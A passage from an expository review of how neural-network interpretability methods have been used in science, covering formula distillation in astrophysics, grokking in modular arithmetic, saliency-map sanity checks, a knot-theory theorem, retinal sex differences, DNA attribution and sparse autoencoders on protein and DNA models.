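which is Newton's law of gravity, since the vector **r** has length r and cancels one of the three powers below the line. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula into the network and learned the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others. A planet's own mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity, so the data reveal it only through the planet's pull on its neighbours, and Mercury and Venus have no moons. With the new masses, the formula predicted the last three years of orbits better than the network had, and as well as Newton's law with the true masses.

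The data came from Horizons, a NASA service that computes positions from a model of the solar system fitted to observations, so the theory of gravity had already shaped them. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover the law only because of the structure they had built in. They also say that their choice of coordinates and scales made learning easier, and people who already know the law can choose coordinates that suit it. In the planetary experiment by Vafa and colleagues, a transformer with none of this structure yielded five wrong laws.

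Even so, the built-in physics did not include the law of gravity. Newton's second and third laws also apply to springs and many other forces, so a researcher could use the same network to look for an unknown force between bodies. She would be relying on general principles she already trusted, as physicists usually do.

### The matter content of the universe

In *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_m$ from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) looked for a formula for Ω_m, the share of the universe's energy density that consists of matter. An earlier network could estimate Ω_m from the positions and speeds of simulated halos with an average error of 5.6%. It also worked on simulations from programs not used in its training, which suggested that it had found something basic.

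To make formulas possible, Shao and colleagues trained a much smaller network with only two numbers in each message. Its error was about 6.4%. They replaced its parts with five formulas, and the error rose only to 6.7%. One of the formulas is

1.21^v × 0.77^(3.29A + B) + 0.12

where v is a halo's rescaled speed, and A and B are sums of the messages from its neighbours. Anyone can calculate this, but it is hard to say what it means. The researchers offer an interpretation only for the two message formulas, which depend on the difference in speed between neighbouring halos. They suggest that larger differences may indicate stronger gravity nearby, and they call this interpretation speculative.

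The message formulas are also partly the researchers' own work. The search found formulas that combined the two halos' speeds in arbitrary proportions, and Shao and colleagues used physical insight to rewrite them with only the difference between the speeds. This made the equation more accurate but a less direct description of the network.

Halos are invisible, so astronomers would need to use the equation on galaxies. The network had failed on simulated galaxies. The equation did better, with average errors between 4% and 16% for six sets of simulations, and between 4% and 12% after the researchers removed catalogues with far more or fewer galaxies than there had been halos in training. But the researchers had first used the known values of Ω_m to adjust one constant separately for each set. An astronomer with a catalogue of real galaxies wouldn't know Ω_m, and the researchers leave how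 to set the constant to future work. The adjustment also makes it hard to tell how much of the advantage over the network came from the equation itself.

The equation was new, and for simulated halos it worked across many programs without further adjustment. It is still unknown whether it expresses a physical relationship. Bartlett and colleagues warn that symbolic regression can return expressions that are mathematically correct but physically meaningless, and that an expression that fits the data well may not fit beyond them. They add that the field has mostly lacked statistical rigour, though newer methods weigh a formula's length against its fit in a more principled way.

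### Formulas for parts of any network

Tan and colleagues built SymTorch, a software package for distillation. A user picks any part of a trained network, and the package records that part's inputs and outputs, searches for formulas that fit them, and can replace the part with one of those formulas. The user can then continue training so that the rest of the network adjusts to the formula.

One of their tests used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic: tiny differences at the start soon grow large. They disguised its three variables as a long list of measurements and trained a network on a single trajectory. The extracted formulas did worse than the network on that trajectory, but much better on average over 200 others. As with dark matter, the simplification removed patterns that fit only the training data. The formulas were not the Lorenz equations, because the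 network had learned its own coordinates and approximated the dynamics imperfectly. But they traced the same two-lobed shape once the researchers converted the coordinates.

In another test, the package recovered exact solutions to the equations for heat, waves and a damped oscillator from networks trained on only ten data points. The researchers had included the governing equations in the training procedure, so the networks only had to find solutions to them.

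Tan and colleagues also replaced parts of one to seven layers of a language model with formulas, which made the model between 2% and 19% faster. Most of the loss in quality came from compressing the layers' inputs and outputs beforehand, and the formulas themselves caused little of it. This is useful for saving computing power, but it doesn't explain what the layers do. The formulas are written in terms of the model's compressed activations, and somebody would have to work out what those stand for before anyone could interpret the formulas the way physicists interpret one about masses and distances.

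### An algorithm for clock arithmetic

Distillation describes the inputs and outputs of each part of a network, while reverse engineering also explains how the weights produce the result. In the standard example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers in training.

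The network places each number on a circle. It turns an input a into cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. The whole number k, called the frequency, determines how many times the points wind around the circle as a goes from 0 to 113. The network does the same with the second input, b. It then combines the two using a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

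and a similar one for the sine. The result is a point for a + b, although the network has never added the two numbers directly. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, which for one frequency is proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For 100 + 20, the score of candidate c is cos(2πk(120 − c)/113). If c = 7, then 120 − c = 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. The network doesn't need to subtract 113 because whole turns around the circle leave the cosine unchanged.

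One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were perfectly precise, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour, 8, scores about 0.998, so a small error could put 8 ahead. With k = 14, the score of 8 falls to 0.71, but 15 scores 0.998. Since 113 is prime, every frequency gives some wrong answer a score this close to 1.

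Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer, 7, scores 5, while 8 scores about −2. The strongest wrong answers, 23 and 104, score about 2.6. The real network gives the frequencies somewhat different weights but works the same way.

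Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The weights that turn each input into activations use only six frequencies substantially, and the later parts of the network use five of those. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 follow a simple formula in a single frequency. The strongest evidence came from interventions. When the researchers replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output badly hurt performance. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the account covers what matters for the network's performance, and what it leaves out seems to be mostly noise.

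Understanding the algorithm also helped explain how the network learned. The network soon memorised the pairs it was shown, but it failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the five frequencies and found that it had been building the algorithm since about pass 1,400, thousands of passes before its answers to new pairs improved. The jump came when the training procedure's pressure towards small weights removed the memorised answers.

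The discovery was about the network rather than arithmetic, since people had not expected training to arrive at this method. The trigonometry is centuries old, and a programmer could add modulo 113 in one line of code. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a great deal of manual work on a very small model. It also depended on recognising familiar mathematics in the weights. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that not every operation in clock arithmetic has a known algorithm of this kind to compare with. For multiplication and other operations, it measures how far the network's weights concentrate on a few waves, without giving a full account of the computation.

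### Two accounts of the same computation

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis from clock arithmetic to groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must output the single shuffle equivalent to b followed by a.

Mathematicians can represent each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network does something equivalent. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the score of a candidate c is

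trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹) )

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c has the same effect as b followed by a, because c⁻¹ then undoes exactly what the two have done. On a clock, the matrices are rotations, and the trace of a rotation is twice the cosine of its angle, so the formula gives the same scores that Nanda and colleagues found, apart from a factor of two.

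Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same kind of problem in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and described a different algorithm. In their account, the neurons sort shuffles into classes, called cosets, and combine facts about the classes. For example, if one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to the bottom, the two together move the top card to the bottom. Enough facts like this identify the combined shuffle without matrix multiplication. They supported their account with interventions and took the disagreement as a sign of how hard it is to establish what a network computes.

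The mathematics helps explain how both accounts could look right. One way to represent a shuffle is as a matrix of ones and zeros, in which each entry shows whether a particular card goes to a particular place. A neuron that tracks where the top card goes is therefore also tracking entries of the matrix. This means the matrices will fit the neuron's activations well whether the network multiplies matrices or sorts shuffles into classes. Telling the two accounts apart requires a test whose result would depend on which account is right.

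Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). They found structure in the networks that both accounts had missed, and gave a more complete description that draws on both. For many of the networks, but not all, they could use this description to prove that the network was highly accurate, which they could not do with the earlier accounts.

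As with clock arithmetic, the group theory was already known, and the discoveries were about the networks. The researchers had advantages that nobody will have with an unknown law. They knew every correct answer, could inspect every weight of a very small network, and had more than a century of mathematics about the task. They still published two different algorithms for the task, each with evidence that seemed to support it.

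## Finding which parts of the input a prediction depends on

Most networks are larger than the ones that learned clock arithmetic, and most don't divide neatly into parts that a formula can replace. Attribution has a more limited goal, which is to score how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction. People then have to work out why those parts matter. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explainable AI and the Scientific Method*, describes a similar division of labour, in which interpretability methods find what data the model relied on and scientists explain why. He considers it equally important to know how the model used the data, but says this information is often unavailable.

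### Gradients, occlusion and counterfactual inputs

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly and everything else stays the same. In occlusion, a cruder method, the researcher deletes an input or covers it with something neutral, then records how much the output changes. The seed bank's analysts used occlusion when they painted the ridge out of their photographs. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* describes a version for DNA called in-silico mutagenesis. Biologists change one letter of the sequence to each of the other three in turn, and score that letter by the largest change in the prediction.

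Gradients and occlusion can give opposite answers. Suppose a model predicts a tomato plant's yield in kilograms as

y = 0.5s + 2 × min(w, 3)

where s is the hours of sun a day, w is the litres of water a day, and min(w, 3) is whichever is smaller, w or 3. Water beyond three litres makes no difference. For a plant with 8 hours of sun and 5 litres of water, the model predicts 4 + 6 = 10 kilograms. The average plant, let us say, gets 6 hours and 4 litres.

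| Method | Score for sun | Score for water |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0 |
| Occlusion, replacing the input with zero | 4 | 6 |
| Occlusion, replacing the input with the average | 1 | 0 |

The gradient for water is zero because the plant already has more than it can use. This is correct for small changes, but readers could wrongly conclude that water doesn't matter. Occlusion makes water the more important input if its value is replaced with zero, but irrelevant if it is replaced with the average, because the average plant also gets more than three litres. Readers therefore can't learn much from an occlusion score unless they know the replacement value.

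A counterfactual input is the original input with the smallest change that alters the prediction. If the grower keeps only plants with a predicted yield of at least 9 kilograms, she would reject this plant if it got just over 2 hours less sun, or just over 2.5 litres less water. The change in sun is the smaller number, so the counterfactual is the input with less sun. But if she measured water in US gallons, the change in water would be about 0.66, and the counterfactual would be the input with less water. The result therefore depends on how someone chooses to compare hours of sun with amounts of water.

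Counterfactuals are easy to check, because anyone can run the altered input through the model. They are harder to use with images, because the smallest change that alters a network's prediction is often spread over scattered pixels, too faint for a person to notice, and people learn nothing from it about the subject of the picture. Researchers can restrict the search to realistic changes by using a second network that generates images, but the result then also depends on what that network has learned.

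Occlusion has a similar difficulty. An X-ray with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may change because of the square itself. Occlusion can also miss inputs that carry the same information. If a hospital prints its name in two corners of every X-ray, covering only one may not change the output. None of these methods shows how the inputs combine, so nobody could reconstruct the tomato formula from the scores in the table.

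### Maps that stay the same when the network changes

With images, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map, which is bright where the pixels matter most. A convincing map, such as one that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird, might look the same if the network had learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and making new maps at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so the maps should change. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method that works from a late layer's activations, did change. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers were randomised.

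They also trained networks on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that only two of the methods fully passed both checks. With the others, a map for a handwritten zero could still look like a zero even though the network had learned from random labels.

Part of the explanation is that some methods copy features of the picture into the map. Guided BackProp discards negative values as it works back through the layers, and what remains tends to trace the edges in the image. Other methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input shows through. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) demonstrates this with a handwritten 3 that remains visible in the map of a network trained on random labels, and offers a modified method that removes the 3 from the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and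 text classification* (2021) compared eight methods, leaving out the multiplication where it could. The maps changed when the weights were randomized for all the methods that don't alter the gradients as they pass back through the network.

Researchers have also objected to the check itself. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the check's outcome depends on the data, so researchers cannot rely on it alone to compare methods. The measure of similarity also matters, because some numerical measures showed a difference between maps that looked alike. Researchers still use the check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to vet a new type of image network.

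Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. A map of random numbers would pass if the numbers depended on the weights. Attribution is safest as a source of hypotheses that people can test in some other way or, in mathematics, sometimes prove.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that do not change when one bends the loop without cutting it. The signature is an algebraic invariant, a whole number connected to four-dimensional geometry. Hyperbolic invariants describe the geometry of the three-dimensional space around the knot, and nobody knew of any connection between them and the signature.

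In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that a knot's signature was related to its hyperbolic invariants. The team included machine-learning researchers at DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney. They computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots from a census and another million random ones, then trained a small network to predict the signature from the hyperbolic invariants. The network was right for 78% of knots it hadn't seen, compared with 25% for a simple baseline, and was never off by more than 2.

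They then scored each invariant by

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all the knots

where L is the loss, xᵢ is the invariant and ∂L/∂xᵢ is the gradient. The vertical bars remove the sign, so that effects in opposite directions don't cancel. The researchers had already put all the invariants on comparable scales, which avoids the problem of hours and litres. They also retrained the network ten times to see how much the scores varied.

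Three numbers stood out, and a new network given only those three did about as well as the original. They describe a tube-shaped surface around the knot, which becomes a parallelogram when cut open and laid flat. One side, the longitudinal translation λ, runs along the knot, and the other, the meridional translation μ, runs around it. Mathematicians write μ as a complex number, so its real and imaginary parts count as two of the three numbers.

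The attribution scores gave no indication of how to combine them. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, describe how they plotted the signature against the real part of μ, saw a curved relationship, and were led to define a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ)

Re stands for the real part. The natural slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, and it is roughly twice the signature. For example, the knot 12a52 has a signature of −8 and a slope of about −18.6. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope captured everything the network had found.

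The mathematicians conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature σ is never larger than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

The volume here is that of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians suspected that knots made by closing up certain braids might break the rule, generated about 36,000 of them, and found counterexamples. They then brought in the injectivity radius, which measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot becomes. It was one of the next most important invariants in the attribution scores. With it, they could prove that

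|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot. In their data, c had to be at least 0.234, and they think that 0.3 may be enough. They also proved that a bound proportional to the volume alone cannot work, by constructing a series of knots in which they twist three strands more and more.

Because they have a proof, the theorem holds whether or not the attribution scores were faithful to the network.

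### How much the network contributed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, objected that the paper and especially the press coverage had exaggerated the role of AI. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds that machine learning contributed to only two. The network's accuracy showed that a relationship existed, and attribution narrowed a dozen invariants to three. People chose those dozen invariants, invented the slope, made the conjecture, looked for exceptions, revised the conjecture and proved it.

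He also argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since there were only twelve inputs, three of them relevant, and almost three million examples. This is plausible, although he didn't carry out the analysis and says he knows very little about knot theory. The criticism is also less damaging than it sounds, because Davies, Veličković and colleagues themselves include a standard statistical method among the possible attribution techniques. This method adds inputs one at a time and keeps those that help. Mathematicians had also overlooked the relationship even though all these tools were available.

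Davis is more impressed by the second result in the same paper, which concerns the ways of shuffling a set of objects. Each pair of shuffles has a polynomial and a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines and can have hundreds of thousands of points. According to a conjecture that had been open for forty years, the polynomial can be calculated from the graph alone. A neural network given the graphs predicted the polynomials' coefficients with accuracies from 63% to 98%. When the researchers gave it only the part of each graph that earlier work had suggested, the accuracies rose above 95%.

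Attribution then picked out regions of the graphs where lines representing swaps that involve the first or last object were unusually common. The mathematicians had not expected these lines to matter, and the network's input did not label them. This clue led them to a way of splitting each graph into two simpler pieces, and they proved that they could calculate the polynomial from such a split. They did not prove that every split of this kind gives the right answer, but they checked that it does for about 3 million graphs of up to seven objects and more than 130,000 larger ones. Davis accepts that simpler statistics could not have done this, though he points out that the researchers had used deep knowledge of the problem to design the network.

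### Sex differences in the retina

In medicine, researchers cannot prove a hypothesis, so they have to test it on new patients. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. The network scored 0.97 on the measure that Zech and colleagues used for X-rays, on which guessing scores 0.5. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result.

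Other networks have since done the task less well. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reviews two of them. Korot and colleagues trained one on 175,825 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. It was right 86.5% of the time, but only 78.6% of the time on images from elsewhere. A network by Munk and colleagues scored 0.80 on photographs, compared with 0.97 for Poplin's, and 0.90 on three-dimensional scans. Korot's network apparently relied on the fovea, the small pit at the centre of vision, and Munk's on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Both findings could be accurate descriptions of how each network works, but neither is a sign that a doctor could look for.

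Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, set out to find such signs. They trained a network to predict sex, studied maps of what it relied on, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. They tested all 14 on a separate set of images, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. They then tested those nine on another new set, and five held up. Male eyes had

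- a greater total length of blood vessels,
- more points where vessels meet or divide,
- more vessel branches,
- a larger area covered by vessels in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and
- a darker region around the optic disc.

The first three are closely related, since a longer network of vessels usually has more branches. The second round of testing, on new images, failed to confirm four of the nine differences that had looked real. If the researchers had stopped at the maps, or even after one test, they would have published a list that was partly wrong.

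The researchers then taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the features. Beforehand, the doctors could not predict sex better than chance or better than a group of 31 people without training in ophthalmology. Afterwards they did significantly better, with a gain of 2.63 standard deviations. That gain is very large relative to the variation in people's scores, but it doesn't mean that the doctors became nearly as accurate as a network. It shows that people could use knowledge the researchers had gained with the network's help. This comes close to the transfer test that Schut and colleagues proposed, although the doctors learned features that people had described and measured, and the network may have relied on different ones.

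Doctors don't need to guess a patient's sex from a photograph; the researchers chose the task as a proof of concept. Ipek Oruc, the study's senior researcher, hopes the method will reveal unknown signs of disease, according to VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). The team has since applied similar methods to diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) used 2,967 images to study whether the disease looks different in men and women. The team matched the two groups for age, ethnicity and severity so that the model could not use differences in these as shortcuts.

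### How each DNA base affects each position

An attribution method can also hide effects that cancel when added together. Biologists train networks to predict an experiment's result at every position along a stretch of DNA. The usual methods then give each base, or letter, a single score for its influence on the whole prediction. If a base raises the predicted signal to its left and lowers it by the same amount to its right, its score is zero.

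PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution) separates such effects by scoring the influence of every input base on every predicted position, which produces a two-dimensional map. Charles McAnany, Julia Zeitlinger and colleagues published the method in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. BPReveal, the laboratory's software, calculates the scores for one predicted position at a time. The scores are based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory that divides a result among its contributors by averaging each one's effect over many combinations of the others. They are on a logarithmic scale, so a score of about 0.69 means that the base doubles the predicted signal.

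The researchers applied PISA to networks that had learned to predict the positions of nucleosomes, the bead-like packages that form when DNA winds around certain proteins (Stowers Institute, 2026). Biologists locate nucleosomes with an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA and leaves the wrapped stretches intact. But the enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, and the networks had learned this bias along with the biology. As with the shortcuts that many hospitals share, testing on another laboratory's data would not reveal the bias if that laboratory used the same enzyme.

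The bias left a distinctive pattern on the PISA maps. The researchers extracted the pattern, trained a separate model on it alone, and subtracted its contribution so that a second network could learn what was left. Maps of the second network revealed sequences that help to position nucleosomes hundreds of bases away. Many of these sequences affected nucleosomes on one side more than the other, and these led the researchers to the boundaries between chromatin domains, regions of folded DNA that determine which genes a regulatory sequence can reach. Biologists normally need expensive three-dimensional experiments to map these boundaries, but the team found thousands of them in nucleosome data alone, often more precisely. Earlier studies had suggested a link between nucleosomes and the boundaries, so the new finding was mainly which sequences are involved.

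The researchers also designed new DNA sequences that their models predicted would arrange nucleosomes in particular ways, and the ones they tested in the laboratory did. This is good evidence that what they extracted about nucleosomes is true of DNA and not only of the network. It is less direct evidence about the boundaries, because a sequence can mark a boundary without causing it. To test that directly, researchers would need to alter the sequences that mark boundaries in living cells and see whether the boundaries move.

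## Reading the internal features of biological models

Attribution points to parts of the input, but people still have to work out what the network detected in them. Researchers can also look for the network's concepts directly in its activations. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. This method is attractive in biology because nobody can read protein or DNA sequences the way people read English.

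### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. If x is the list of activations from one layer of the model under study, the encoder turns x into a list of feature values z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, f replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. In many older autoencoders, z is shorter than x, which makes it a compressed version of x. In a sparse autoencoder, z is usually many times longer than x, but almost all of its entries are zero for any one input. The idea, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains, is that a large body of text covers many concepts, but a single sentence involves only a few.

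Training lowers the loss

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term adds up the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the feature values, ‖z‖₁, weighted by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest feature values, setting the rest to zero.

Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). To rebuild the activations (3, 3), the autoencoder could set the first two features to 3, for a total of 6, or set the third to about 4.2. Both options work equally well, but the second has a smaller total and so a smaller penalty. An input that excites both neurons equally can therefore have its own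 feature, and two neurons can represent three concepts.

Researchers have found by trial that sparse features often mean something to people, but they have to check each one because nothing in the training loss requires a feature to be meaningful.

### Matching features to known biology

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied the method to ESM-2, a language model of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 was trained to fill in hidden amino acids in natural sequences. The version they studied has six layers, each with 320 activations per amino acid. Using activations from 5 million proteins, they trained one autoencoder per layer, each with 10,240 features. When they put the rebuilt activations back into ESM-2, its predictions got only slightly worse. By their measure, the autoencoders preserved at least 98% of what each layer contributed.

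The next step is to find the proteins on which a feature is most active and see what they have in common. Simon and Zou automated much of this by comparing the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database that records where each protein has a binding site, a structural motif and so on. They scored each pair of a feature and a concept by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

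Precision is the share of the feature's marked amino acids that carry the annotation. Recall is usually the share of annotated amino acids that the feature marks, but Simon and Zou counted annotated regions instead, because many features are much narrower than the annotations. One feature marks just two positions in a region hundreds of amino acids long, and it marks them in every such region they tested. Its recall is 1 by their count but would be 0.011 by the usual one.

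They counted a feature as matching a concept if F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

| | Most matches in any layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 46 | 15 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Features from a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first two rows is partly because the dictionary's 10,240 features have many more chances to match than the 320 neurons. At best, about 14% of a layer's neurons and 25% of its features match. These features pass the shuffled-copy check, which is like the one Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. But even the shuffled copy produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids, so features that simple may reflect the sequences rather than anything ESM-2 has learned.

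A match shows that a feature is active in the right places, but not that ESM-2 uses it. Simon and Zou tested whether ESM-2 uses three features that are active on glycines repeating at every third position, as they do in collagen, the protein in skin and tendons. They turned the features up at a single glycine and hid the amino acid three positions later. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Turning up features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were turned up. Simon and Zou tested only a few short sequences, and chose glycine repeats because the expected effect is easy to measure.

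A group at MIT led by Bonnie Berger published a similar study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The researchers gave the output of their sparse autoencoder to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which labelled it with protein names, families and related pathways, according to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. Berger told MIT News that such features could reveal new biology, but the study did not show that they do.

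### Features that match nothing

Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the InterPLM features match Swiss-Prot concepts. Any new knowledge would have to be among the rest, but most of those may not be new. A feature can lack a match simply because nobody has catalogued its pattern. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of one kind of short protein motif listed only about 350 of them in 2025, because finding a motif by experiment is slow.

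Simon and Zou found gaps of this kind even among features that did match. One feature marks a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. Every protein on which it was highly active had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, except one. A second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for that protein, so Swiss-Prot was evidently missing the label. They also used a feature to propose binding sites in a family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, but said these sites would need further work to validate.

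To describe features without relying on matches to Swiss-Prot concepts, they showed Claude about 40 proteins for each of 1,200 features, along with how active the feature was on each protein. Claude wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict the feature's activity on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This suggests that many unmatched features are consistent enough to describe. However, Claude also had the proteins' names, families and known functions, and it wrote its descriptions in those terms. One unmatched feature detected a type of helix that biologists had already named.

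Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, looked for features that matter for a particular property, whether or not they match an annotation. They trained sparse autoencoders on a larger version of ESM-2, then trained linear probes to predict protein properties from the features. The features with the largest weights in a probe are candidates for the cause of the property. For proteins found in the cell's nucleus, the top features marked nuclear localisation signals, short stretches of the sequence that direct a protein to the nucleus. Adams and colleagues argue that if nobody had known about these signals, the probe would have provided a strong hypothesis.

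That may be true, but a biologist without this knowledge would also have had to reject other candidates. One of the top features for proteins outside the cell is active only on cuticle proteins, which support the outer skeleton of insects. It predicts the location correctly because cuticle proteins are found there, but biologists can't learn from it how they get there. In an early layer, the top feature for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, marked the start of the protein chain, where such regions are common.

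Another feature helps to predict which proteins sit in membranes, and it is mostly active on runs of the amino acid alanine. Nobody knows why these runs should matter for the prediction. Adams and colleagues say the feature could come from bias in the training data, a flaw in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. They left the experiments that might distinguish between these explanations to future work. Neither they nor Simon and Zou confirmed an unmatched feature in the laboratory.

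*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied small antibody fragments called nanobodies. Features associated with a high melting temperature picked out some amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, and others whose role nobody had described, which the study presents as candidates. It says that working out what a feature means still depends heavily on experts examining it by hand.

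A candidate feature may also be an artifact of the autoencoder. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that single features in protein models often still mix several concepts. They use biological meanings to guide the autoencoder's training, which should make features easier to read but also pulls them towards concepts that people already have. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose whose title states that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A biologist would therefore want to retrain the autoencoder and check whether an unmatched feature reappears before spending months on it in the laboratory.

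### Viral DNA in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a language model of DNA, trained on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and reported several features with a biological meaning. One of them, number 19,746, is active on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. Evo 2 learned this distinction from raw sequence, without any labels for prophages. Biologists already knew about prophages, so this is a rediscovery.

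*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on a wider set of genomes. In some genomes, the feature was active exactly where the prophages were. In others, it gave a noisy signal throughout or was active in places without prophages. After nearby signals were grouped, it scored 0.636 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This is respectable for a feature that nobody designed as a detector, given that a classifier the researchers trained on Evo 2 for this purpose scored 0.680. But someone who had looked only at a few genomes where the feature matched the prophages would have overestimated how closely it corresponds to the concept of a prophage.

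### The claim of a new Alzheimer's biomarker

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the AI neuroscience company Prima Mente claimed to have found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers. *Life Sciences*, a page on Goodfire's website, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The evidence comes from Goodfire's own research post, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

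When cells die, fragments of their DNA enter the blood. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA sequences, including such fragments. Its training data also included methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

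Goodfire wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Linear probes could read both the methylation and the length of a fragment from the last layer of Pleiades, but this did not show which of them the classifier used. Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradients to score how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

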